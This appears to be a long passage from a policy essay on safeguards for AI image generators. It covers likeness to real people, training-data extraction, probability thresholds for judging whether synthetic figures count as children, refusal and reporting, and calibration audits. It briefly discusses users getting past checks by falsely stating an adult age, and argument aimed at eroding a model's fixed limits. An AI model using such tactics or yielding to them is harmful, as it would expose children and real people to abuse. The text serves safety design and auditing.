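A generated face may also resemble a real person because the generator learned from that person's photograph. In their 2021 paper *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!*, Patrick Tinsley, Adam Czajka and Patrick Flynn looked for signs of this by using five face matchers to compare faces from StyleGAN2, an older generator, with the photographs it was trained on. Some matchers showed that information about identity had passed from the training photographs into the generated faces, and others did not. This makes it hard to certify that a figure resembles nobody, because the result can depend on the choice of matcher.

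Outright copying is easier to prove. For *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2023) selected the 350,000 most frequently duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion. They used each image's caption to generate 500 pictures, or 175 million in all. Using a strict similarity test, they found that the generator had reproduced 94 of the training images almost exactly. Most of the copies they extracted were photographs of a recognisable person.

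Ninety-four copies out of 350,000 images is about one in 3,700, and the researchers had chosen the images that the generator was most likely to have memorised. Near-exact copying must have been much rarer for ordinary requests. But the test compared whole pictures, so it would have missed a memorised face placed in a new scene, even though the person's friends might recognise it immediately. The experiment is therefore good evidence that copying happens, but it doesn't reliably measure how often generated people resemble real ones.

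Developers can reduce copying by removing duplicates from the training data, because generators are more likely to memorise an image that appears many times. No change to the training data could prevent chance resemblance, however, since any realistic face will look like somebody's.

### Names, uploads, consent and resemblance

Developers have mostly relied on signs that a user wants a picture of a real person, such as a name in the request or an uploaded photograph, rather than judging whether the image resembles someone.

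OpenAI designed its earlier DALL·E generators not to produce any images of public figures. In March 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o, it relaxed this rule to allow educational, satirical and political uses. According to an addendum to the model's system card, users could now generate images of adult public figures, subject to OpenAI's rules on matters such as violence and erotic content, and public figures could opt out. The generator was still meant to refuse photorealistic images of public figures who were minors.

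An opt-out protects people who know that it exists and whom the generator can draw from their name alone. This is reasonable for a head of government. It does little for a private person, because the generator usually can't draw them from their name. The danger to them comes from someone who has their photograph.

Later that year, OpenAI set a stricter rule for its video generator, Sora 2. At launch, the company blocked requests for videos of public figures and allowed real people to appear only if they had consented through a feature in which they recorded their own face and voice. Its rule for still images had instead allowed depictions of public figures unless they objected.

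The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 doesn't set out a rule for public figures. The system checks an upload together with the request, which helps it recognise a malicious edit that neither would reveal alone. OpenAI's tests group fabricated or compromising depictions of real people with religious satire, attempts to defeat the safeguards and several other things. In that category, unsafe images would have reached the user in 1.64% of tests with the Sunburst version, 1.53% with Flare and 2.08% with the older Images 2.0. The figures don't show how many of these failures involved a likeness.

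Each kind of rule fails in its own way:

| Basis of the rule | What the system needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The text of the request | Resemblance that nobody requested |
| Uploaded photograph | The upload | Likenesses made without one |
| Consent | Proof that the person consenting is the person shown | People who never enrolled, unless real people are blocked by default |
| Resemblance | A gallery of real faces | Anyone outside the gallery, and identity evoked without a face |

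Rules based on names can also produce false alarms. Many private people share a name with someone famous, and a novelist may give a character the name of a minor politician without knowing it. A rule based on uploaded images avoids this problem, but applying it requires distinguishing photographs of real people from synthetic images. X's January restriction on Grok's edits of real people depends on the same distinction.

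If a user uploads a portrait and the generator returns a figure in a different setting, software can compare the generated face directly with the original. With a false match rate of one in a million, this comparison will almost never produce a match by accident. The same is true when a complainant sends a platform a photograph and the address of an offending image. Checking consent also involves comparing two faces. Only a general check for resemblance requires searching through everybody's faces.

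### Would it take a database of everyone?

Critics of a general resemblance check object that it would require mass biometric matching. To discover that a generated woman looks like a particular nurse in Aarhus, the developer needs the nurse's face in its gallery. It can't know in advance whom a figure will resemble, so it would need the faces of as many people as possible, including children if the check is to protect them. Most of these people have never used its product.

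The law already restricts building such a gallery. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or security-camera footage, which is the obvious way to collect faces on this scale. European data protection law also strictly limits processing biometric data to identify people. A company could try to reduce the risk by deleting the photographs and storing only the lists of numbers, but those lists are the data used to identify people. If thieves stole them, people could not change their faces as they would a password.

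Supporters of checking outputs can fairly reply that private people need protection most and are least likely to notice a likeness themselves, and that a law like the Danish draft, which doesn't require intent, gives publishers a reason to want some assurance before they use a portrait. But the arithmetic above shows that a universal gallery would not provide this assurance, even though it would require everyone's biometric data. A search would nearly always find a match. With 100 million faces, it would return about 100 people for a portrait that depicts none of them, and the publisher would still not know whether any of them had a genuine complaint.

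The objection is much weaker against smaller searches. A developer could check outputs against people who have asked for protection and supplied their own photographs. In 2025 YouTube introduced a similar service, which lets creators enrol their faces and find videos that may use them. Even so, if 10,000 people enrolled with an image generator that produced a million portraits a day, a false match rate of one in a million per comparison would wrongly flag about 10,000 portraits daily. If the developer searched only portraits in sensitive settings, and these made up 1% of the total, the number would fall to about 100, which a small team could review.

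A developer can also look for copies of its training images without identifying anyone, because it already has the images and can use software that detects near-identical pictures. This would catch the kind of copying that Carlini and colleagues found, but not a familiar face in a new scene.

These checks do little for a teenager who isn't famous, hasn't enrolled anywhere and happens to look like a figure in a generated picture. Their remedy is to complain after publication, which requires only comparing two faces. The best evidence would come from friends and classmates, who are far more likely than a trained stranger to know whether the picture looks like the teenager.

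## Choosing a threshold and acting on uncertainty

Checks of apparent age and likeness leave some cases uncertain, but an image generator still has to show or withhold each picture, and a moderator has to report an image or let it go. The certainty required before acting should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The cost of each mistake

Let p be the probability that a figure counts as a child. A system that treats the figure as an adult makes a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C(false adult). If it treats the figure as a child, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false child). Treating the figure as a child is at least as good when

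(1 − p) × C(false child) ≤ p × C(false adult),

which rearranges to

p ≥ C(false child) / [C(false child) + C(false adult)].

If a false adult is 99 times as bad as a false child, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 1%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. Conversely, anyone who uses a threshold t implicitly treats a false adult as (1 − t) / t times as bad as a false child. Nobody has measured the true ratio, but a rough value is often enough. Ratios of 50 and 200 give thresholds of about 2% and 0.5%, and most figures fall clearly above or clearly below both.

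For a synthetic person, p depends on the rule for which figures count as children. Suppose a site counts a figure as a child when most viewers see one. Its software estimates that the median viewer would guess 21 for one portrait, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 2 years. If the error follows a bell curve, the chance that the median guess is below 18 is Φ((18 − 21) / 2) ≈ 6.7%. With a 1% threshold, the site should treat the figure as a child, even though its best guess is that most viewers see an adult. The site has therefore chosen both the share of viewers who must see a child for the figure to count as one (more than 50%) and the chance of being wrong about that share that it will accept (1%).

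### What a "child" label is worth

A classifier that returns only a label doesn't give p directly. The probability behind the label depends on the base rate, as the figures for OpenAI's 2025 upload classifier show. Its recall for photorealistic children was 97%, and it wrongly labelled as "child" about 270 of the 2,890 or so other test images, a false-child rate of about 9%. If a share b of uploads shows a child,

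precision = 0.97b / [0.97b + 0.0935(1 − b)].

| Share of images showing a child | Chance that a "child" label is right | Chance that an image without the label shows a child |
|---|---|---|
| 28% (the test set) | 80% | 1.3% |
| 5% | about 35% | 0.2% |
| 1% | about 10% | 0.03% |

In the bottom row, nine out of ten "child" labels are wrong. The remaining 10% chance that a labeled image shows a child is still ten times the 1% threshold, so a company with that threshold should act on every label. The last column shows that if children are as common as in the test set, even an image *without* the label has a 1.3% chance of showing a child. That is also above the threshold, so the same company shouldn't rely on the label to let any image through.

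These figures assume that both error rates stay the same when the mix of images changes, which they may not. In OpenAI's test, many of the images without a photorealistic child weren't photorealistic at all, and those were easier to classify correctly. If all the other uploads showed photorealistic adults, the false-child rate could be as high as 22%, and precision would fall to about 19% in the middle row and 4% in the bottom one. Recall would fall if most of the children were 17. The calculation also assumes that the test set had exactly 4,000 images and that OpenAI's labels were correct. It concerns uploads, so it is only a rough guide to generated pictures.

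The base rate can differ between users as well as between sites. If one in five requests from an account with a history of violations would produce a picture of a child, a "child" label on the next picture is about 72% likely to be right. This supports OpenAI's suggestion, in its guide for developers, to add friction to repeated misuse and intervene on accounts.

### Refusing a picture and reporting a person

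OpenAI has used two thresholds. Its upload classifier treated unclear cases as children, which stopped people from editing the picture. The same OpenAI card mentions reports to NCMEC only for confirmed matches with known CSAM, which also led to a ban. Meta told its moderators to treat people of uncertain age as adults.

The usual defence of such a difference is that a wrong refusal denies someone a picture, while a wrong report can expose an innocent person to a police inquiry and take up investigators' time. If a wrong report is a quarter as bad as failing to report a real child, the threshold for reporting is 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. A "child" label that is 10% likely to be right then meets the 1% threshold for refusal but not the 20% threshold for reporting, so a company can refuse the image and not report it without contradicting itself.

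Amazon used the same threshold to remove suspected CSAM from its AI training data and to report it. The company scans public web data before training its models, and in 2025 it removed and reported 1,098,047 possible cases. Amazon (2026) told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that human reviewers later confirmed only 4,376 of them and that it had retracted the other reports, about 250 for each confirmed case. According to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company had deliberately chosen an "over-inclusive threshold".

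The low threshold was sensible for removing images, because losing 250 harmless ones hardly affects an enormous training set, but it was a poor choice for reporting them. The scan looked for known images rather than judging age, but a low threshold combined with a low base rate would have the same effect on age judgements. The totals in Amazon's transparency report imply that its other 22,124 reports that year were all of confirmed material, so the company could meet a much higher standard elsewhere. False reports also take attention away from true ones. Meta acknowledges in its letter to the Senate that in many countries, reports can outpace law enforcement's capacity to assess and act on them.

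Using different thresholds is defensible, but that doesn't justify Meta's default of treating people as adults when reviewers are unsure. If "unsure" includes images that are as likely to show a child as an adult, the default puts the threshold above 50%. Under the cost rule, a threshold that high is right only if failing to report an abused child is no worse than wrongly reporting a picture of an adult, which very few people would accept. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, answered critics by pointing to the company's multilayered review process, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Further layers help only if images classified as showing adults can still reach them.

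The two kinds of error also don't affect the company equally. It hears from users it wrongly reports, but a child whose image it fails to report may never know that anyone looked at the image, so the company has a reason to set a higher threshold for reporting than an outsider would. American law limits this somewhat by requiring companies to report apparent child sexual exploitation once they become aware of it, and "apparent" is a lower standard than "certain".

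The default is also a problem because it changes the label as well as the action. A moderator who decides that a 40% chance doesn't justify a report could record "age unclear, not reported". If the moderator records "adult" instead, anyone who trains software on those records will teach it the same error.

### Challenge ages

Shops and websites often apply a simpler version of the cost rule by setting a challenge age. To see how the two are related, suppose that the harm of a false adult grows in proportion to the share of viewers who see a child, so that this share can stand in for p. If viewers' estimates follow a bell curve, the share exceeds a threshold t whenever the centre of the estimates is below

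18 + z × SD,

where z is the number of standard deviations that leaves a share t in the tail of the curve (2.33 for 1%). The cost ratio and the spread of viewers' estimates together determine the challenge age:

| Cost of a false adult, relative to a false child | Threshold | Challenge age, SD 1.8 | SD 3 | SD 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 9 times | 10% | 20.3 | 21.8 | 23.4 |
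| 99 times | 1% | 22.2 | 25.0 | 27.8 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 23.6 | 27.3 | 31.0 |

With a ratio of 99 and a spread of 3 years, the threshold is 25, the familiar age below which shops ask for ID. The match is partly a coincidence, because shops want to know customers' real ages, which generated people don't have. A shop can also be more cautious than a generator, because wrongly challenging an adult causes very little inconvenience.

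A challenge age is cruder than the cost rule because it applies the same cut-off however much viewers disagree about a figure's age. If viewers' estimates centre on 24 with a standard deviation of 1.8 years, only about one viewer in 2,300 sees someone under 18, but a challenge age of 25 counts the figure as a child. If the estimates for a second figure centre on 26 with a standard deviation of 4.2 years, nearly 3% of viewers see a minor, but the figure passes. With a 1% threshold, the cost rule would pass the first figure and count the second as a child.

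A single age still has practical advantages. Staff can remember it, outsiders can check whether a company follows it, and it doesn't require software that produces reliable probabilities. NIST's report cards plot how often each algorithm passes 16-year-olds and stops 25-year-olds at different challenge ages, so a buyer can see how many more 25-year-olds would be stopped if the challenge age were a year higher. But the table allows only for disagreement among viewers. Software adds more error, so a company that relies on it needs a larger buffer. Gaul and colleagues, for example, had to raise one estimator's cut-off to 32.

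### When the stated age contradicts the picture

A request may describe a figure as 25, but the resulting picture may look like a child. Before the picture exists, the stated age is useful evidence because generators roughly follow requested ages. Once the picture is available, a stated adult age should count for almost nothing under an impression test. If the user wanted a 25-year-old, the generator made a mistake, and showing the picture would not correct it.

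One could reply that the statement is still evidence of good faith. It may be, but its value depends on how many people with bad intentions would say the same thing:

odds after the statement = odds before × (share of bad-faith users who state an adult age / share of good-faith users who do).

If half of bad-faith users and all good-faith users state an adult age, the statement halves the odds of bad faith. Once users learn that stating an adult age unlocks a picture, nearly everyone who wants the picture will do so, and the statement becomes worthless as evidence. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives a similar reason for refusing to write political messages tailored to the user who asks for them. If users could get such messages by describing themselves, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to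 influence.

The Model Spec also asks models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous. The two instructions are compatible because the user's intentions are separate from the figure's appearance, and an honest user can still receive a picture of someone who looks 15.

In sexual settings, a stated age below 18 should count even when the figure looks adult. OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors covers fictional characters, and in a written story there is no appearance to judge. Its worked example identifies a character only as a high-school freshman, so a stated age doesn't have to be a number. A stated age can therefore make an adult-looking figure count as a child, but it can't make a childlike figure count as an adult. This is reasonable because claiming that a figure is an adult takes no effort, and accepting the claim could release a seriously harmful picture. Very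 little is lost by accepting a claim that a figure in a sexual request is a child.

### Refuse, ask, alter or review

A system in doubt doesn't have to choose between showing the picture it was asked for and showing nothing:

| Response | What an honest user loses | What can still go wrong | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The picture | Little, for this request | Sexual requests that leave the age in doubt |
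| Ask about the age | A little time | The user can give any answer | Harmless settings |
| Make the figure plainly adult | A younger-looking adult figure | The generator may miss the intended age | Requests with an adult subject and no suggestion of a child |
| Decline only the sexual element | That element | The rest may serve the same purpose | Scenes with a clear point without it |
| Send to human review | Time and privacy | The reviewer may also be wrong | Before a report |

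Asking about age takes little effort, but the answer has the same weakness as any other stated age. It can guide what the generator draws but shouldn't affect the check on the finished picture. For an ordinary portrait, the question is often unnecessary, and the Model Spec discourages trivial questions.

Because the person is synthetic, a generator can redraw the figure as plainly adult, which a moderator can't do for someone in a photograph. If viewers' age estimates have a standard deviation of 3 years, raising the average estimate from 21 to 30 cuts the share who see a minor from 16% to about one in 30,000. Redrawing is suitable only on services that allow the adult version, and the finished picture still needs to be checked. It is the wrong response when the user asked for a child, because the problem is then the request itself.

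OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 give some evidence about altering requests in general. In "thinking" mode, the model was trained to turn requests that break the rules into safe pictures, so far fewer of its images broke the rules than in standard mode. The share of safe outcomes was almost the same in both modes, which means the checks would have caught most of the avoided violations anyway. Altering the request mainly helped users, who received a safe picture instead of a blocked one.

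Producing a safe picture instead of blocking the request seems to be much less common with sexual requests. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5, the Sunburst version produced a safe picture for 10.4% of prompts designed to elicit forbidden sexual content, and the system blocked another 89.1%. In the other eight policy areas, between 73% and 90% of prompts ended in a safe picture. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a violent scene often still makes sense without the gore, whereas a sexual request may have no other content.

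When a request also includes non-sexual content, a system can decline only the sexual part. For the story about the high-school freshman, the Model Spec recommends refusing the sexual content and offering a story about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences. This works well for a writer with a real story to tell. If the user has clearly shown a sexual interest in children, even a non-sexual picture of the same figure could feed that interest, so refusing everything is safer. Anthropic's listed responses to such requests include warnings, modified prompts, account restrictions and bans. The company also trains its Claude language models to offer prevention messages when they detect a likely request for CSAM.

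The cost rule also indicates when human review is worthwhile. If a review costs R and always gives the right answer, it is better than either automatic decision when

R < p × C(false adult) and R < (1 − p) × C(false child).

Suppose that a review carries a loss of 1 unit, a wrong report 20 and a missed child 80. Review is then worthwhile for any image with a probability between 1.25% and 95% of showing a child, which covers practically every unclear case. But if a generator's wrongly refusing a picture is no worse than taking up a reviewer's time, review is never better than refusing, and the system should simply refuse. Companies should therefore use reviewers mainly before reports, bans and other serious steps.

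The assumption that reviewers are always right is especially doubtful for synthetic people, because a reviewer can only give another impression of the figure. A panel of reviewers would do better, but it would cost more and expose more people to the material.

### Who pays for caution

A low threshold shifts mistakes onto adults who look young. OpenAI's upload classifier labelled about a fifth of the adults in its test as children. Because software tends to judge the same face the same way each time, the result is probably closer to 200 adults in a thousand being unable to edit most pictures of themselves than to every adult being refused on one picture in five. The cost rule adds up refusals without considering whether they keep falling on the same people, so it understates how unfair they are.

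A company can offer real people an alternative, such as proving their age, though they would have to hand over identity documents to change the background of a photograph. Synthetic people have no documents. A refusal does not harm them, but it does harm users who wanted the picture and, less directly, real adults who look young and seldom see anyone like themselves in romantic scenes or swimwear advertisements.

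Errors that differ between ethnic groups make this worse. Consider a challenge age of 25 and software whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 years. If the errors centre on zero, the software stops 16% of figures with an apparent age of 28. For a group whose ages it underestimates by two years, it stops 37%, so more adults in that group lose access. If it instead overestimates a group's ages by two years, the chance that a figure who looks 17 will pass rises from 0.4% to 2.3%, so children in that group are less protected. NIST's tests found differences between groups large enough to matter in practice.

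Changing the overall challenge age can't solve both problems, because raising it hurts the first group and lowering it hurts the second. Separate cut-offs for each group could, but the system would first have to sort faces by ethnicity, which is intrusive and error-prone. It is better to correct the estimates and then apply the same probability threshold to everyone. For synthetic people, a correct estimate is one that matches the age viewers perceive, so a company would also need viewers from more than one background. Otherwise, it could build the viewers' shared misjudgement of an unfamiliar group into the software.

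### Absolute rules

Many people will find this calculation offensive because it seems to imply that satisfying enough users could make up for producing a sexual image of a child. Developers' published principles reject that trade-off. Sexual content involving minors is the only category that the Model Spec prohibits in all circumstances. Anthropic's principles for Claude ban generating CSAM absolutely, and Claude is not supposed to weigh that ban against other considerations.

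Anthropic gives practical as well as moral reasons for fixed limits. They make behaviour predictable and are harder for users to erode through argument or gradual pressure. A persuasive case for crossing one should make Claude more suspicious. Anthropic accepts that such a rule may be mistaken in a small number of edge cases, but thinks the benefits outweigh those mistakes. These are good reasons, because if a system could be persuaded that a particular sexual picture of a child was justified, people would put a great deal of effort into persuading it.

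An absolute rule determines what to do once a figure counts as a child, but not which figures count. Banning every sexual picture with any chance of showing a child would amount to banning all sexual pictures of people, because even when a figure's apparent age centres on 30, about one viewer in 30,000 might see a minor. That is a coherent policy, and OpenAI came close to it in 2025, when it aimed to block erotic images in general. Under such a ban, an error about age alone can't release a forbidden picture. But the company still has to decide which images are sexual, and that judgement also has unclear cases and needs a threshold.

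Anthropic's ban applies when Claude would knowingly produce forbidden material or thinks it "quite likely" that it would. In less clear cases, Claude uses ordinary judgement to weigh the possible harm, and Anthropic adds that excessive refusals have serious downsides of their own. The "quite likely" threshold is presumably a good deal higher than 1%. On its own, it would be far too lax for a portrait in which 37% of viewers see a child, so most of the protection in unclear cases has to come from Claude's judgement. Because the harm is so severe, Claude should still refuse when the probability is low.

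The first of the two percentages, the share of viewers that makes a figure a child, only settles what the word "child" means for someone with no real age. A defender of absolute rules could fairly say that choosing it doesn't require weighing harm against anything else. Choosing the second percentage does require a judgment about how bad each kind of error is relative to the other, because a system that can't be certain how viewers would see a figure has to accept some risk of error. This weighing is compatible with an absolute rule if it only determines how cautiously the system decides whether a figure counts as a child. After that, no stated purpose, adult age in a caption or amount of money should change the answer.

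## How to check that decisions match the uncertainty

A company can adopt a 1% threshold without knowing whether one in a hundred of the figures its software scores at 1% really count as children. An outside auditor can check this, mostly using images no more sensitive than ordinary portraits, such as a generated picture of a teenager in a winter coat at a bus stop.

### Building a reference from viewers

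Suppose the auditor collects 600 such portraits. Most of the figures should look between 15 and 24, since software seldom classifies a figure who looks 6 as an adult or one who looks 50 as a child. The auditor shows each portrait to a panel of viewers, without the prompt or the software's result, and asks how old the person looks and whether the person looks under 18. Because the figures have no true age, the auditor uses the spread of the viewers' answers instead.

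The organisers of the ChaLearn contests, public competitions in computer vision, built references like this from photographs. For the 2015 contest, at least 10 people labelled each of 4,699 images, according to *MetaAge* (2022), and their average served as the right answer. The 2016 contest also used the standard deviation of the votes, of which there were nearly 145,000. *Apparent Age Estimation Using Ensemble of Deep Learning Models* (2016) counts 7,591 images in that contest, so each had about 19 votes. (Foitos and colleagues, whose set is exactly the same size, report about 38.)

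The contests measured the error on each image as

ε = 1 − exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²),

where x is the software's estimate, μ is the average of the viewers' estimates and σ is their standard deviation. The error is 0 for a perfect match and approaches 1 as the estimate moves away from the average. If viewers' estimates centre on 19 with a standard deviation of 3 years, and the software answers 22, then ε = 1 − exp(−9 / 18) ≈ 0.39.

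The formula gives the same three-year error a penalty of 0.75 if the standard deviation of viewers' guesses is 1.8 years, but only 0.23 if it is 4.2. The penalty is smaller when viewers disagree more because the software's answer is then less unusual. With the wider spread, nearly a quarter of viewers would also guess 22 or older, compared with about 5% with the narrower one.

The contest results can be compared with the error of a viewer picked at random, which would average 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29 if viewers' guesses follow a bell curve. *DAGER* (2017) reports 0.2411 for the winner of the 2016 contest and 0.319 for its own, much smaller system. By this measure, the winner predicted the panel's average somewhat better than a typical panel member, and DAGER did slightly worse than one.

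The measure suits synthetic people because it doesn't involve a date of birth. *Applying Artificial Intelligence for Age Estimation in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2022) leaves it out because the software there estimates real ages. But the measure is a poor guide to safety. For the portrait that centres on 19, an answer of 16 gets the same error score as an answer of 22, although only the higher answer risks passing a child as an adult. The formula also penalises a given error least on the version of that portrait with the widest spread, where 41% of viewers see a minor. Many of the contest's training images showed people between 20 and 40, so a good overall result is weak evidence of accuracy on teenagers.

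### Who should sit on the panel

The panel should preferably be adults from the countries where the product is sold, with a mix of ages and ethnic backgrounds, because viewers from one background may share a bias. It shouldn't consist of the company's own moderators. If they also labelled the training data, the test would mostly show that the software had learned their habits.

The auditor should also look at each group of viewers separately before combining them. Suppose 60% of viewers in one country see a minor in a portrait and 30% in another do. If the panel has equal numbers from each country, the combined share is 45%, so a majority rule would classify the person in the portrait as an adult even though most viewers in the first country see a minor. A company that operates in both countries could use the higher share everywhere or apply a different rule in each, but it would not see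 that choice from the average alone.

An average age is an even worse match for a legal impression test. If six viewers out of ten say 17 and the other four say 23, the average is 19.4, but most of them see a child. The auditor therefore needs to ask viewers directly whether the person looks under 18. For the British test, the auditor could follow the statute and ask whether the image gives the impression of a child.

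A panel's answer is good evidence of what an "ordinary person" (the American wording) would conclude, but it isn't a legal ruling. In Canada, a court applies the "reasonable observer" standard and might decide that most of the panel had looked carelessly. In England, the reasoning in *Land* suggests that a judge might not let a jury hear about the panel, because jurors can see the picture for themselves. A company can still use the panel to estimate how a jury would react.

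The panel must also be larger than those used in the contests. About 19 viewers are enough to average out most individual error in an estimated age, but estimating the share who see a minor takes more. If 45% of all viewers would see a minor in a portrait, a panel of 20 has about a one-in-four chance of having a majority who do. The auditor would then mark the software wrong even though its answer matched the wider public's. More viewers would help with these portraits, and the results for evenly split ones belong in a separate row.

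### Do the probabilities come true?

To test calibration, the auditor needs the software's scores as well as its verdicts, and must know what the scores are meant to predict. For the portrait that 37% of viewers see as under 18, the right score is 37% if the score is meant to predict the share of viewers who see a minor, but close to zero if it is meant to predict whether most viewers do.

In a hypothetical audit of 100 portraits under the majority rule, the auditor groups portraits with similar scores and compares each group's score with how often the panel judged the person shown to be a minor.

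| Software's score | Portraits | Count as children | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 2 | 4% | 2 points |
| 20% | 30 | 9 | 30% | 10 points |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of portraits in each group:

0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

So the scores are off by six percentage points on average. The Brier score is instead calculated from individual portraits, as the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the figure counts as a child and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A portrait scored at 2% adds 0.98² ≈ 0.96 to the total if it turns out to count as a child, and almost nothing if it doesn't. The Brier score for all 100 portraits is about 0.129.

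An auditor needs both the expected calibration error and the Brier score. Since 25 of the 100 figures count as children, software that gave every portrait a score of 25% would have an expected calibration error of zero. It would still be useless, because it couldn't distinguish the figures that count as children from the rest. This failure would show up in the Brier score, which would rise to 0.188.

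Ambiguous portraits can also cause a high Brier score, even if the software is good. If the auditor scores forecasts against individual viewers' answers, even a perfect forecast of 37% has an expected Brier score of 0.37 × 0.63 ≈ 0.23, because the viewers disagree. Brier scores for two systems are therefore comparable only if both judged the same portraits.

The smallest gap in the table may be the most serious, because a company with a threshold of 3% would pass all 50 portraits in the top row, although two of them (4%) count as children. Two cases in 50 could be due to chance, since about a quarter of such tests would find two or more even if the true rate were 2%. To be 95% sure that a group's true rate is below 1%, the auditor would need about 300 portraits with no cases. A test that spreads its portraits evenly across all scores will usually have too few near a cautious company's threshold.

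### Good probabilities, bad threshold

Even if the company corrects its scores to 4%, 30% and 70%, which match the panel exactly on these portraits, its decisions can still be bad. The next table shows the total harm at three thresholds for the corrected scores, counting each false child as 1 unit and each false adult as either 9 or 99.

| Threshold | False adults | False children | Total harm at 9 to 1 | Total harm at 99 to 1 |
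|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 of 25 | 6 of 75 | 105 | 1,095 |
| 10% | 2 of 25 | 27 of 75 | 45 | 225 |
| 1% | 0 of 25 | 75 of 75 | 75 | 75 |

Calibration is the same in every row. The 50% threshold, which many classifiers use by default, lets through 44% of the figures who count as children. As the rule for weighting the two errors predicts, 10% is the best of the three thresholds when a false adult is nine times as bad as a false child, and 1% is best when it is 99 times as bad.

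With a threshold of 1%, however, the company treats every figure as a child. That is the right decision given these scores, but it shows that the software is too crude for the job. Half of the portraits share a score of 4%, and probably many of those 50 show figures whom hardly anyone would take for a minor. Moving the threshold can't separate these figures from the two who count as children, though better software might.

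### Error rates by age and group

An auditor can also test decisions directly, which is often the only option when a company won't release its scores. The auditor should report the false-adult rate at each apparent age below 18 and the false-child rate at each age above it. A company that sets a challenge age deliberately accepts some false-child decisions at 19 or 20, so the auditor also needs to report what the company intended.

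Breaking the results down further by group quickly increases the number of portraits and judgements needed. At 300 portraits for each combination of four apparent ages (14 to 17), two sexes and six ethnic groups, the auditor would need 14,400 portraits. Twenty viewers for each portrait would mean 288,000 judgements, about twice as many as in the 2016 contest. The auditor could reduce this work by starting with perhaps 50 portraits per combination and adding more where the early results look worst.

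A synthetic person has no recorded ethnicity, so the auditor has to group figures by how viewers perceive them. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) used such labels to test three classifiers that flag sexual and other "not safe for work" pictures. They ran the classifiers on thousands of photographs without such content, so every flag was a false alarm. One classifier flagged only one of 11,685 images without people. It flagged 7.5% of a collection of web images with people, and its false-alarm rate was 17.9 percentage points higher for women than for men. If those two figures cover the same images, it flagged about 19% of the women and about 1% of the men.

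All three classifiers flagged women more often than men, and Leu and colleagues also found more false alarms for younger people. If a system checks age only when an image is flagged, this bias also affects whose age it checks. But the audit's "young" category covers ages 15 to 29, so the results can't show whether the classifiers treated minors differently from adults.

Leu and colleagues couldn't measure how many sexual images the classifiers missed, because they had no properly labelled collection of such images. Auditing age judgements is easier because ordinary portraits of children are as lawful as those of adults. An auditor can therefore count, in the same test, how many children are judged to be adults and how many adults are judged to be children.

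### The same portrait should get the same verdict

Whether a user asks for a poster or a birthday card, or writes in French or English, doesn't affect how old a figure looks. An auditor can submit the same portrait many times, varying only details like these, and count how often the verdict changes.

Some systems give different answers to identical requests, so the auditor should also repeat each request word for word. If the verdict on a portrait changes in 8% of pairs of identical requests and 9% of pairs with different wording, the system is inconsistent and the wording has little effect. If the figures are 1% and 9%, the wording accounts for most of the changes.

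A system that gives inconsistent verdicts on the same picture is riskier than its average accuracy suggests. If it correctly treats a figure as a child nine times out of ten, and each answer is independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. A company could reduce this risk by storing its first verdict on a picture and reusing it.

A company may sensibly allow an ordinary portrait of a figure and refuse a sexual picture of the same figure, because the threshold depends on the setting. But the estimate of the figure's apparent age should be the same in both cases, and the verdict on a finished picture should not change just because the user has stated an adult age.

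An auditor can't run this test with ordinary access to a product, because a new request usually produces a new picture. If the verdict changes, the auditor can't tell whether the wording changed it or the figure looked older. The company would have to let the auditor send a fixed picture directly to its safety check. The auditor should also read the result alongside the error rates, because software that calls everyone an adult would be consistent but wrong about every figure who looks like a minor.

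### Testing with prohibited material

Tests on ordinary portraits can't show whether software judges age equally well in sexual images, where mistakes do the most harm. Testing this directly could mean producing illegal pictures. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) said companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether their models could make CSAM, or would "face significant legal risk" if they did. As a result, it said, developers couldn't identify when their safeguards failed.

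Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to solve this. It lets the Secretary of State create defences for authorised people who investigate whether a technology was made or adapted to produce prohibited material, or who test whether it could be used that way. An earlier version of the bill dealt only with child sexual abuse. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the government widened it to include extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

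The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but it does not itself authorise any testing. The Secretary of State must first make regulations, which, according to the memorandum, Parliament has to approve, and then authorise particular testers. It isn't clear that the government has made the regulations yet. Without them, a developer who produced an illegal image during a test could not rely on this defence, however good the reason for the test.

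The regulations may attach conditions and fees to an authorisation, make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine, and allow the Secretary of State to suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The details are still to come, but PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) describes a planned group that would protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support testers' wellbeing.

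The defence can apply to a list of offences that includes those on pseudo-photographs and prohibited images of children, but not the Act's new offence on pornography that portrays someone as under 16. That offence has its own defence for people with a legitimate reason, and ministers can add to the list, so the gap may not matter much. A larger limitation is that a British defence can't protect a company from prosecution in another country where it runs the same test.

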